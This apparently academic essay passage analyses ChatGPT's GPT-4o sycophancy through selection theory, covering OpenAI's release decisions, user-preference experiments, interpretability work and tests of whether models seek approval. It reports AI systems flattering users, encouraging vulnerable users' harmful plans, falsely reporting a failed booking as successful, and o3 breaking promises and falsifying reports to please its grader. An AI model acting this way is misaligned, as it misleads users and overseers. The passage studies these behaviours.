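In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder sets out to produce a particular kind of animal, from what he called unconscious selection, in which breeders change a breed without intending to. Someone who keeps pointers wants good dogs and breeds from the best ones, but has "no wish or expectation of permanently altering the breed", which still changes over many generations. Darwin cited two flocks of Leicester sheep whose owners, Buckley and Burgess, had bred them purely from the same original stock for more than fifty years. Nobody suspected either owner of bringing in other blood, yet the flocks had come to look like different varieties.

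The word "unconscious" is a little misleading, because these breeders knew that they were choosing and what they liked. They didn't know, or didn't care, how their choices would change the breed over time. The breed would not have changed without their intentions, but they intended only to have good animals the next year.

Users who press thumbs-up are in much the same position, since each of them means to mark one good answer. OpenAI's engineers are a less exact match, because they meant to change the model into one that people liked better. By Darwin's distinction, they were selecting methodically for approval, and perhaps unconsciously for flattery. They could also see less than Darwin's breeders, who looked at a dog before choosing it, because an engineer who trains on a score may never read the answers that score well.

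### Knowing that a loop exists and knowing what it favors

Asking whether OpenAI "knew" combines three questions: whether staff knew that users' approval was shaping the model, whether they knew that this favored flattery, and whether they wanted a flattering model. A person can know that approval is shaping the model and be wrong about what it favors. A person can also foresee the flattery and dislike it, or want flattery without knowing that ratings produce it. In that last case, the wish would not explain the model's flattery, because it made no difference to what happened.

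OpenAI's staff knew about the loop because they built it. They added the thumbs signal deliberately and for a sensible reason. OpenAI explained that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

They also had general reasons to suspect what it might favor. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher had identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy as a behavior for ChatGPT to avoid. OpenAI acknowledged that it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at the company, told the reporters that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was foreseen."

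Another, more recent sign came in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this put the new behavior "on our radar".

None of this amounts to knowing that a particular reward signal, at a particular weight, was making the April update more flattering. To know that, OpenAI would have needed to measure sycophancy in the candidate models before the release.

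### The decision to release HH

The two main accounts of the release agree on most points. OpenAI published its own within about a week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries published theirs in November 2025, after the Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously.

| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| What testers said | Some felt that the behavior was slightly off, and some worried about tone and style, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |
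| What the A/B test showed | The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily |
| What was missing | A sycophancy test among the checks before release | The same, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022 and OpenAI was working on one |
| Why OpenAI released it | Positive signals from users, against the testers' subjective doubts | Performance metrics won out over the testers' impressions |

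The accounts conflict over whether the testers named the problem. OpenAI wrote that the testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times about a Slack channel on that subject. Both could be true if the testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but recorded their formal objection as one about tone. Or the employees, speaking months later, may have used a word that had since become common, or OpenAI may have understated the warning. The dated messages in the channel could settle this.

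Even by OpenAI's own account, the people who made the decision knew that experienced testers disliked the model. OpenAI said it had considered whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" when the evaluations and A/B results were good. It released the update, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The good results were not evidence against the testers' objection, because none of them measured what the testers had noticed. OpenAI's offline evaluations covered subjects such as math, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. If flattery wins approval, a flattering model should do well in an A/B test that measures approval. HH would therefore be expected to succeed whether it was unusually useful or unusually flattering.

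The same applies to the return rate. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had introduced detailed tracking of usage in early 2023, which was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." But people also return to things that make them feel good, so the return rate cannot show whether a new version is more useful or better at making people feel good.

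Both accounts support the view that OpenAI intended to release a model that users liked and would return to, but neither contains evidence that anyone wanted it to be more sycophantic. The closest evidence is Altman's announcement that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", which shows that OpenAI planned to change the model's manner. The reporting therefore suggests unconscious selection in Darwin's sense, though by people who had more warning than Darwin's breeders did. That conclusion would change if a document showed that a manager had attributed HH's results to flattery and recommended releasing it for that reason.

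### Pettit's rolling ball

Everything so far concerns how the flattery arose and reached the public. The philosopher Philip Pettit noticed that a trait's effects can also explain its resilience, meaning how reliably it would persist under conditions that haven't occurred. *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (Pettit, 2000) describes a ball rolling along a straight line, with little posts on either side of its path. Nothing disturbs the ball, so it never touches the posts, and they don't explain why it began to roll straight or why it continues to. But if a gust of wind pushed the ball sideways, the posts would send it back, so they do explain why its straight rolling is resilient.

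A social institution can be resilient in the same way. Suppose golf clubs became popular simply because people enjoy playing golf, but they also help members make business contacts. If the fees rose sharply, members would think about leaving, notice that they would lose those contacts, and mostly stay. The contacts would then protect golf clubs from decline, even though they didn't help the clubs spread. Pettit calls this virtual selection, a selection process that isn't operating now but would begin if something threatened the institution.

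What the developer knew matters for flattery because the origin of the trait is uncertain. If a model learned to validate its users entirely from example answers, as several open models largely seem to have done, users' approval would not explain where the habit came from. It would explain why the habit is hard to get rid of, though, if the developer had trained it out and then put it back after users complained.

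Virtual selection may make functional explanation too easy again, because anyone can say that a useful thing would come back if it disappeared. Pettit requires more than this. Some sociologists explain social inequality by the need to fill unattractive but important jobs. Pettit points out that if inequality declined, people might all notice the loss and still be unable to restore it individually. The explanation works only if some central body, such as a government, would restore it.

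Pettit's best example is harsh criminal sentencing. Suppose the media publicize every outrageous crime, the public reacts with outrage, and politicians who want re-election can respond effectively in a short television clip only by promising harsher penalties. A government that has read the criminology might reduce sentences, and crime might even fall. But sooner or later someone will commit an outrageous crime of the kind whose sentences were reduced, and the penalties will go back up. This can happen even if nobody wants harsh sentencing for its own sake and the public doesn't reason carefully.

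Chatbots have the kind of central body Pettit requires, since their developer can restore an old model or retrain a new one, but it is unclear whether the developer would do either.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI unintentionally ran something close to this experiment in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Willison noted that users had no transition period and that their old GPT-4o conversations opened in the new model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5 as less validating and more likely to push back against delusional thinking.

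Some users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. The post said the model had a "warmth and understanding that felt... human." Within days, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, he admitted that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

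This looks like Pettit's ball touching a post. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, users reacted, and OpenAI restored it. Altman wrote that OpenAI "will watch usage to determine how long to support it." From then on, users' attachment was actively keeping the model available, so the selection was no longer merely virtual.

But in January, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, though some business customers kept it in their customized chatbots until April 3 (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026). The protests continued, but this time OpenAI did not bring the model back. In October, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), described a campaign still running eight months after the retirement. On Reddit, supporters were asking Altman for the model, and one proposed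 that OpenAI at least publish its weights.

The 0.1 percent figure is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems. By then, paying customers had to look for GPT-4o to use it, and everyone else got a newer model by default. The figure measures how many people sought it out under those conditions, which is little evidence of how many would have preferred it in a fair comparison.

More importantly, a trait can outlast the model that had it. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters had "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2", which offered more personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It gave these improvements as a reason it could now retire GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* likewise describe a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, as directly reflecting users' feedback on tone and conversational flow. So the trait users missed may have survived in the newer models, and the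 August protest may have had a more lasting effect than bringing back one model for six months.

GPT-4o's supporters talked about warmth, conversational style and help with creative work, so what they wanted back may not have been flattery. A model can be warm and still tell someone not to stop taking their medication. This is Hempel's problem of functional equivalents again. If users push a developer to restore something they like, it may restore warmth, humor or flattery, and only the return of flattery would support the claim that flattery is resilient. To find out which returned, someone would have to give GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 the same sycophancy test. If sycophancy fell with GPT-5 and rose again in its successors, and OpenAI's records connected the rise to the complaints, the case for resilience would be good. OpenAI's announcements contain no such comparison.

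Public reaction may hold a chatbot's manner within a range, neither gushing nor cold, as the posts on both sides do for the ball in Pettit's example. Pettit compares resilience to a stable equilibrium, such as the equal numbers of males and females in many species. If one sex becomes rare, parents who produce more of it have an advantage, and the ratio returns to even. In April 2025, users' ridicule made OpenAI withdraw a version of ChatGPT that flattered too much. In August, their complaints made it restore one that they found warmer. Two episodes are not much evidence that public reaction has this effect, and different users may have been complaining each time. But the episodes fit this explanation better than the idea that users always push towards more flattery.

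### Do people prefer a flatterer and go back to it?

Experiments can test directly whether flattery attracts people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a third, for a total of 2,405 participants.

In one experiment, people imagined themselves in a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took the narrator's side or didn't. The flattering replies were real answers from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, well before the April update. To produce the other replies, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite these answers to reach the opposite verdict in the same style. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives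 over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat their behavior either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the reverse.

People rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. Their ratings of how likely they were to use the same source again for similar questions were also 13 percent higher. In the live chats, that difference was about 0.6 of a point on a seven-point scale. These ratings measured what people said they would do, not how many came back.

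The researchers also varied the tone of the written replies, from machine-like to that of a close friend. Tone made no significant difference to how likely people said they were to return, after correction for the number of outcomes tested. People therefore seem to be drawn by the endorsement rather than the friendly manner. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia couldn't separate these two effects in their measurements of reward gaps.

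The design's weakness is that it compares a flattering chatbot with a critical one, with no balanced adviser in either experiment. People may simply dislike a chatbot instructed to find their behavior unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports something closer to a fair choice. Its 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to continue talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was picked by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice.

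So flattery can win an A/B test like OpenAI's even when users don't think it helps them more. But 45.4 percent preferred one of the alternatives, so choosing flattery would disappoint a large minority.

It is less clear whether people return more often over time. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) followed people who used a sycophantic, a balanced or a challenging AI for three weeks. Use of the AI for subjective personal questions rose significantly in the sycophantic group and not in the balanced one. However, a direct comparison of the trends in the three groups found no significant difference (p = 0.99), so the study does not show that flattery caused the rise. The best evidence about real behavior is still what four OpenAI employees told the Times about HH's daily return rate, but OpenAI has not published those figures, and HH differed from the other candidates in more than flattery.

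What a developer selects for through user feedback depends partly on the question it asks. In the same paper, people compared a model's original answers with those of a version the researchers had retrained. They preferred the originals when asked only which they liked at that moment. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version more often than before, though not significantly more than half the time.

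Users can know that models flatter people without noticing when it happens to them. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the *Science* paper, told Stanford University (2026) that "users are aware that models behave in sycophantic and flattering ways". Yet participants described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest about as often as they did the critical one. Similarly, most people know that advertising works, but few can say which advertisement made them buy a product. The people giving the ratings can therefore be in Darwin's position too, with a general idea of the process but no awareness of their own part in it.

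### Selection among products and companies

If users prefer flattery, competition between companies might select for it even if no company trained on users' ratings. Like Elster, Pettit accepts that competition can spread a profitable practice among firms, but doubts that many other institutions have gone through a similar process.

For chatbots, the argument would need evidence that companies' models differ in how much they flatter, and that these differences last long enough to matter. It would also need evidence that users move to the more flattering models because of the flattery, and not because of price, coding ability or which app came with their phone. Finally, it would have to show that the companies that gained users passed the trait on to their next models, while the others shrank or closed.

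Even then, the process would be slow. Suppose two chatbots start with equal numbers of users and gain no new ones. The flattering one keeps 95 percent of its users each month and the blunt one keeps 94 percent. After a year, the flattering one has 53 percent of the remaining users, and after five years about 65 percent. Most chatbots get a new model long before then.

Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models, from seven developers, affirmed users' actions on average 49 percent more often than people did. The market could have produced this pattern by driving out blunt chatbots, but so could developers training on similar text, copying similar example answers and collecting similar ratings. There is no list of failed blunt chatbots to support the market explanation.

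Managers also react to competition before it puts them out of business. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5 percent by the end of the year. If a company makes its chatbot more flattering to meet such a goal, competition is part of the cause, but people choose the change for the results they expect. Market selection in the strict sense eliminates companies that don't adapt.

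Cheng and colleagues think that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce the harm, because flattery encourages people to adopt and use a product. Their experiments support the premise that people prefer flattery, but they don't measure a market, and the April outcry shows that flattering too much can hurt a company. Testing their view would require data on people switching between chatbots, for instance after one company made its model less sycophantic and changed nothing else.

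### How much awareness a selection explanation can survive

The developer's knowledge doesn't by itself weaken a selection explanation, because the training program makes the same updates whatever the engineers expect. Whether the developer wanted the result matters more, and one test is what staff would have done if flattery had stopped winning extra approval. If they would have accepted a plainer model that users liked just as well, they wanted approval, and flattery happened to win it. If they would have written flattering example answers or told the model in its system prompt to praise people, they wanted flattery itself. Selection might still be their method, as it is for a breeder who sets out to produce a flat-faced dog, but the breeder's aim would explain why the process favored flat faces. If staff had put the flattery in directly, without using ratings or A/B tests, the selection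 explanation would be false.

The case where staff notice the trait and keep it falls between these. If they keep flattery only while users reward it, users' approval still sustains the trait, now through a manager's decision as well as a score. If they would keep it even after users tired of it, something else is sustaining it.

The evidence about HH is consistent with a company that wanted approval, had reason to suspect what approval would favor and didn't check. Selection can therefore still explain how the flattery grew in training, but the release also needs an intentional explanation, because people chose HH for its popularity. By the time OpenAI made the versions that followed GPT-5, it had heard in detail what GPT-4o's admirers missed, and it set out to provide more of it. If GPT-5.1 is warmer than GPT-5, the main reason is that OpenAI wanted it to be. If it is also more sycophantic,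 an investigator would have to ask separately whether anyone wanted that.

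## Testing whether the model itself aims at approval

OpenAI wanted people to approve of GPT-4o, but we can't infer from this whether GPT-4o had any aim of its own, just as a greyhound's breeder wants to win races while the dog may only want to catch the lure. The answer affects how to fix the flattery. If the model flatters out of habit, ordinary tests should reveal it and further training can weaken it. But if it flatters to win approval, penalizing flattery may only produce a model that flatters where nobody is checking.

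### Why the trait is there and what produces it now

In 1961, the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler in New Hampshire had started flying south on the night of August 25. One answer is that the bird's physiology was responding to shortening days and the recent arrival of cold air. Another is that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so selection favored birds that left in time. Mayr called the first kind of cause proximate and the second ultimate. Both can be true, and a biologist who has found one still has to look for the other.

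Two years later, Niko Tinbergen, who studied animals, divided the study of behavior into four questions: what triggers a behavior, how it develops in the individual, how it affects survival, and how it evolved. For a language model, the questions of development and evolution are nearly the same, because training both develops the model and selects its behavior. What triggers a behavior remains a separate question, about what happens in the network between the prompt and the reply, after its weights have stopped changing.

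"Approval made flattering answers more common" and "the model wanted approval" can both be true, because the first gives an ultimate cause of flattery and the second a proximate one. For example, parents look after their children because they want them to be well, and they have that wish because selection favored ancestors who looked after their children. But the wish differs from the effect that selection favored, since few parents are trying to spread their genes.

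Feedback training could have produced a model with no aim, which agrees whenever a user states a view. It could also have produced one that aims at approval, or one that aims at something else that tends to win approval, such as making the user feel better. All three could have earned the same ratings. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris built their behavioral selection model of AI motivation on this point.

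### When agreement and approval come apart

A model that agrees out of habit and a model that aims at approval give the same reply in most conversations, because people who state a view usually like to hear it confirmed. To tell them apart, we need to test cases where agreeing would not win approval.

The obvious test is to have a user announce that compliments will get a thumbs-down. A model with only a fixed habit would praise the user anyway, and one that aimed at approval would turn critical. Unfortunately, so would a model that simply follows instructions. A better test separates the people who might approve. Suppose a model has learned what its current user likes and also what is liked by the raters whose scores shape its training:

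| What drives the flattery | Raters reward agreement, user wants correction | Raters reward correction, user wants agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of agreeing | Flatters | Flatters |
| An aim of scoring well with raters | Flatters | Corrects |
| An aim of pleasing the user | Corrects | Flatters |

Ernest Nagel, who tried to repair Hempel's account of the heart, also proposed criteria for goal-directed behavior. They include *persistence*, which means continuing toward a result despite disturbances, and *plasticity*, which means being able to reach the result by different means or from different starting points. If a user dismissed a compliment as insincere, a model with a habit of praising would probably offer another. A model that aimed at approval should try something else, perhaps a joke or a frank criticism, and keep adjusting until the user was satisfied.

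A homing missile meets both criteria, so a model could meet them without having feelings or consciously wanting to be liked. Meeting them would show only that the prospect of approval steers the model's replies, which is what we need to know to predict those replies.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett based a theory of mind on prediction. Taking the *intentional stance* towards something means predicting its behavior by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Someone taking the *design stance* instead predicts its behavior from how it works, as we do with an alarm clock. Dennett held that if the intentional stance reliably succeeds where simpler methods fail, the thing really does have beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them. By this standard, we may say that GPT-4o wanted approval if that assumption correctly predicts replies that the simple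 rule "it agrees with whatever the user says" gets wrong. The enthusiastic answer about the soggy cereal cafe fits both the assumption and the rule, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

### A model that flattered only some users

The year before OpenAI's April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one set of conversations, the user told a chatbot therapist about wanting to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. Some users, whom the researchers called "gameable", rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them, while the rest preferred sound advice.

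Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while advising the others properly. When the researchers showed it two users who differed only in their described character, it encouraged one and gave the other good advice. It scored the same on standard sycophancy tests as it had before training.

A habit of agreeing with everyone can't explain this, but the model may have learned a narrower habit of encouraging harmful plans whenever a user's profile contained certain cues, which is what the ratings rewarded. The effect also appeared when the profiles didn't describe the gameable users as gullible, which suggests that any reliable cue would do. But the harmful behavior often carried over to kinds of conversation that the model hadn't trained on, so it had learned something broader than a response to a few phrases. A more decisive test would introduce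 users who show in some unfamiliar way that they would welcome encouragement. If the model aimed at approval, it should encourage these users' harmful plans too, whereas a model that had only learned to respond to the old cues would not.

In another experiment, a chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking at all. One route to approval replaced another, but the chatbot's weights changed in between, so the plasticity may belong to the training process, which samples many answers and strengthens whatever scores well. To attribute it to the model, we would have to see the model switch methods within a conversation, after training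 had ended.

Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it sometimes proposed manipulating the user for that purpose. Taken literally, this reasoning suggests that the model was misguidedly trying to help rather than trying to win approval. The researchers drew no conclusions about intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

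### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct test of an aim is to change what would achieve it and see whether the behavior changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) does this with versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the automated process that scores its work) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A "belief" here is roughly a claim that the model repeats when asked and that affects its behavior.

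To change these beliefs, the researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and training manuals. The documents described what the grader and other parties preferred, but never how an AI model behaved, because the model might have imitated that behavior. The researchers avoided putting the claims in the prompt because a capable model may treat them as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a prompt as a test when it described a conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences, and wrote the code in the user's preferred style.

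Each set of documents described two parties with opposing preferences. In preliminary experiments that described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that the other parties shared it. After reading that European law required a certain coding style, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership concluded that the leadership must want that style too. Giving the grader and the leadership opposing preferences ruled out this inference. The researchers then trained a second copy with the preferences swapped and measured how much the two copies' behavior differed.

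They first tested harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks in code, at four points in a training run that included no safety training. As the run progressed, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, the leadership and European law. Conflicts between those other parties had much less effect, and this changed little over the run. This difference counts against the possibility that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents or more obedient to any authority.

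The next experiment pitted honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then could complete its work only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Taught the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
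| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late version. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports.

A fixed habit of breaking promises can't produce rates of 87 and 9 percent in two copies of the same model. A general habit of doing whatever o3 believed the grader would reward could explain the difference, but it would lead to the same behavior as an aim of earning reward, and on Dennett's view no further fact would separate the two. This difference is the best evidence so far that training can select for a behavior and also give the model an aim that produces it. The method can't show whether the model sought reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

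The result has limits, most of which Højmark and colleagues point out. It comes from a single training run and from short tasks, mainly in programming. Fine-tuning on either set of documents also had the side effect of making the early version break its promise much less often than before, probably because the documents made honesty more prominent.

None of this work tested flattery. The researchers note that a model might reason about graders on programming tasks but rely on rules of thumb for satisfying users in ordinary chat. GPT-4o's flattery occurred in ordinary chat, so we can't infer its cause from o3's broken promises.

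Someone could test the predictions in the earlier table by adapting the method to use documents about what raters and users think of agreement. With a thumbs signal, users are the raters, so the documents would have to distinguish the person in the conversation from the people whose ratings affect training. The method may also be weak at detecting an aim of pleasing users. To validate it, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party. The method consistently identified the models trained to please the grader and leadership, but in three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers think the training had worked poorly on this model. Anyone using the method to study flattery would still need to fix the problem first, or they might mistake an aim of pleasing users for a habit.

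### What directions inside the model can show

Researchers have also looked for the proximate causes of sycophancy in models' internal activations. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) describes persona vectors, a 2025 method that generates contrasting answers from a written description of a trait, then extracts the direction in the activations that separates them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used such a direction to make OLMo-3 more sycophantic. Subtracting such a direction makes a model less sycophantic.

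What such a direction measures depends on the contrast used to find it. Yang and colleagues found theirs using 450 multiple-choice questions in which the user had stated an opinion. The two completions in each pair differed only in the final letter, which matched the user's opinion in one and not in the other. The resulting direction separates agreeing from disagreeing, and we should expect to find such a direction whether the model agrees out of habit or to gain approval.

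Directions in a model's activations can show whether sycophancy has one internal source or several. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* compared agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise. The two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction in the early layers but separate directions by the middle layers. Praise had a different direction throughout. In one Qwen model, pushing the activations towards false agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed the rates of the other two behaviors by at most 1.0.

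This is some evidence against a single drive to please, because such a drive ought to raise praise and agreement together. The evidence isn't strong, since one aim can work through separate means, as when a salesperson both smiles and shakes hands. The researchers also built their examples from arithmetic problems and simple facts, varying praise and agreement independently. That method is good for finding separate mechanisms, but it is poorly suited to finding anything that might coordinate them.

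Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied questions that a model answered correctly by itself but got wrong once the user suggested a wrong answer. They found where the error began by copying activations from the first case into the second, layer by layer. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the user's opinion started to affect the outcome at around layer 12, but the model settled on an answer only from layer 17. A few attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, carried the opinion. Disabling them removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely affected accuracy on questions without a suggested answer.

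The same heads carried opinions phrased in other ways, but a bare "Are you sure?" worked through different heads. So at least two mechanisms produce what users would call the model giving in.

This is a good proximate explanation of agreement, and it doesn't involve approval. Approval could still matter, because a model that agreed in order to be liked would also have to read the user's opinion from the prompt. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, but testing for that aim would mean keeping the opinion the same and varying whether the user would welcome agreement.

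Even a successful intervention may not identify what normally causes the behavior, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Kelkar and colleagues tried directions for general roles, such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, which other researchers had extracted without sycophancy in mind. On average, these achieved 68 percent of the effect of a purpose-built anti-sycophancy direction in one model and 98 percent in another, although they were almost at right angles to it. In the second model, random directions also tended to reduce sycophancy. The method doesn't always work, either. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding no usable direction for giving in to pushback.

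Evidence that a model aims at approval would have to involve a representation of the person or process judging it. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found evidence of this kind in Claude Fable 5. When its researchers pushed the model's activations away from a representation of the grader during training, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. To test flattery in the same way, researchers could look for a representation of the user's likely approval and suppress it to see whether the flattery stopped.

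### The case against reading minds into models

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warn researchers against concluding too quickly that models have aims. They compare research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe delighted researchers by signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unintentionally prompting the right signs.

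They complain that research on scheming relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated language. For example, one study of models that cheated at chess defined cheating to include unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. They also object that many experiments give a model two conflicting instructions inside a sinister story. Nobody would be alarmed if a model wavered between two desserts after being told to recommend one and also told that the other was better.

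The same complaints apply to much of what people said about GPT-4o. Users who present an idea with great excitement may be prompting the excited reply, much as Nim's trainers prompted his signs, so a screenshot of the reply is weak evidence without a control that asks the same question neutrally.

Their most general objection is that a model has no single character that could have an aim. They compare it to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly, which tells us little about what the actor wants offstage. One can reply that this matters less if the model nearly always plays the same part. If the assistant in ChatGPT consistently seeks approval, that aim predicts its behavior whether it belongs to the model or to the role. But the prediction might not hold in other roles, because the aim might change with the role.

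Summerfield and colleagues treat the intentional stance as a bias, a tendency to see beliefs and desires in anything that acts a little like a person, whereas Dennett recommended it as a method. The two views are compatible, because people can adopt the stance too readily and still be right to adopt it where it predicts better than the alternatives. Some philosophers add that anyone who denies that models have beliefs and desires must provide another explanation that works equally well.

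*Lessons from a Chimp* appeals to parsimony, the principle that we shouldn't credit a system with complex thinking when a simpler explanation is available. For o3, parsimony arguably favors an aim, because one sensitivity to the grader accounts for its choice of quotation marks, its broken promises and its false reports, which would otherwise each need a separate habit. The o3 experiment also had much of what Summerfield and colleagues ask for, including a stated hypothesis, measured rates and control conditions. For flattery, parsimony favors separate habits, because researchers have found separate mechanisms for praise, for agreement with a stated opinion and for retreat under pressure, and nobody has yet found behavior that needs a common aim to explain it.

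### Can selection give a model's states their meaning?

Some philosophers think that selection helps determine what a mental state is about, as well as explaining why it exists. This view is called teleosemantics. When a small dark thing moves past a frog, a state in the frog's brain makes it snap its tongue. On one version of the theory, the state represents food because selection kept such states for helping earlier frogs catch food. A frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore made a mistake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, many philosophers regard the possibility of such mistakes as essential to representation.

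Suppose feedback training strengthened some state in GPT-4o because the state was active when a user would welcome agreement and led to agreeable replies that scored well. By this theory, the state could represent that agreement will please the user, and the model would be mistaken whenever the user hated flattery. The selection explanation would then support a claim about the model's mind.

Researchers disagree about whether a language model's states can have the right kind of history. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that they can. On their account, a state must carry information about something, and selection must have favored it for carrying that information. They argue that training a chatbot to be accurate can favor states that carry information about the world, even though the model has met the world only through text. *Do LLMs Really Represent the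 World?* (ICML 2026) challenges this view. It argues that a pretrained model's states represent only which words tend to occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as people express these in text and in their judgments of answers. Cojocariu (2026) similarly argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that language models borrow their connection to the world from human raters.

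These critics doubt that a model can represent dogs or rain, but their arguments make it easier to believe that it represents approval. If fine-tuning directs a model's states towards what people believe and how they judge answers, those states would be about things like users' opinions and raters' preferences.

Teleosemantics is meant to explain how thoughts can be about things without assuming other thoughts, so the selection it relies on must not depend on anyone's intentions. Raters who press thumbs-up do have intentions, but like Darwin's dog owners, they didn't intend the lasting change they helped cause, and none of them chose a state inside the network. It's unclear whether this makes the process unintentional enough for the theory. The absence of reproduction is less of a problem, because the encyclopedia lists learning and Garson's differential retention among the processes philosophers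 have proposed.

A history of selection doesn't always settle what a state represents, either. Philosophers disagree about whether the frog's state represents food or just small, dark, moving things, since the two usually occurred together. In GPT-4o's training, "the user believes this", "this is probably true" and "agreeing with this will score well" may often have been true together too, so selection could have favored the same state whichever of these it represented. Theories that don't depend on selection might help. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) finds strong evidence for representation on two of them, one based on the information a state carries and the other on whether its structure mirrors the world's. But a state can carry information about a user's opinion and the likely score at once, so these theories face a similar problem.

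Representing approval is not the same as wanting it. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a system can have states with content without having a mind. A model might also represent that a user would be pleased without this affecting its reply. To show that GPT-4o flattered users to gain approval, researchers would have to suppress the state that represented approval and find that the flattery stopped while the model could still report what the user believed.

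## Predicting new behavior from what was selected

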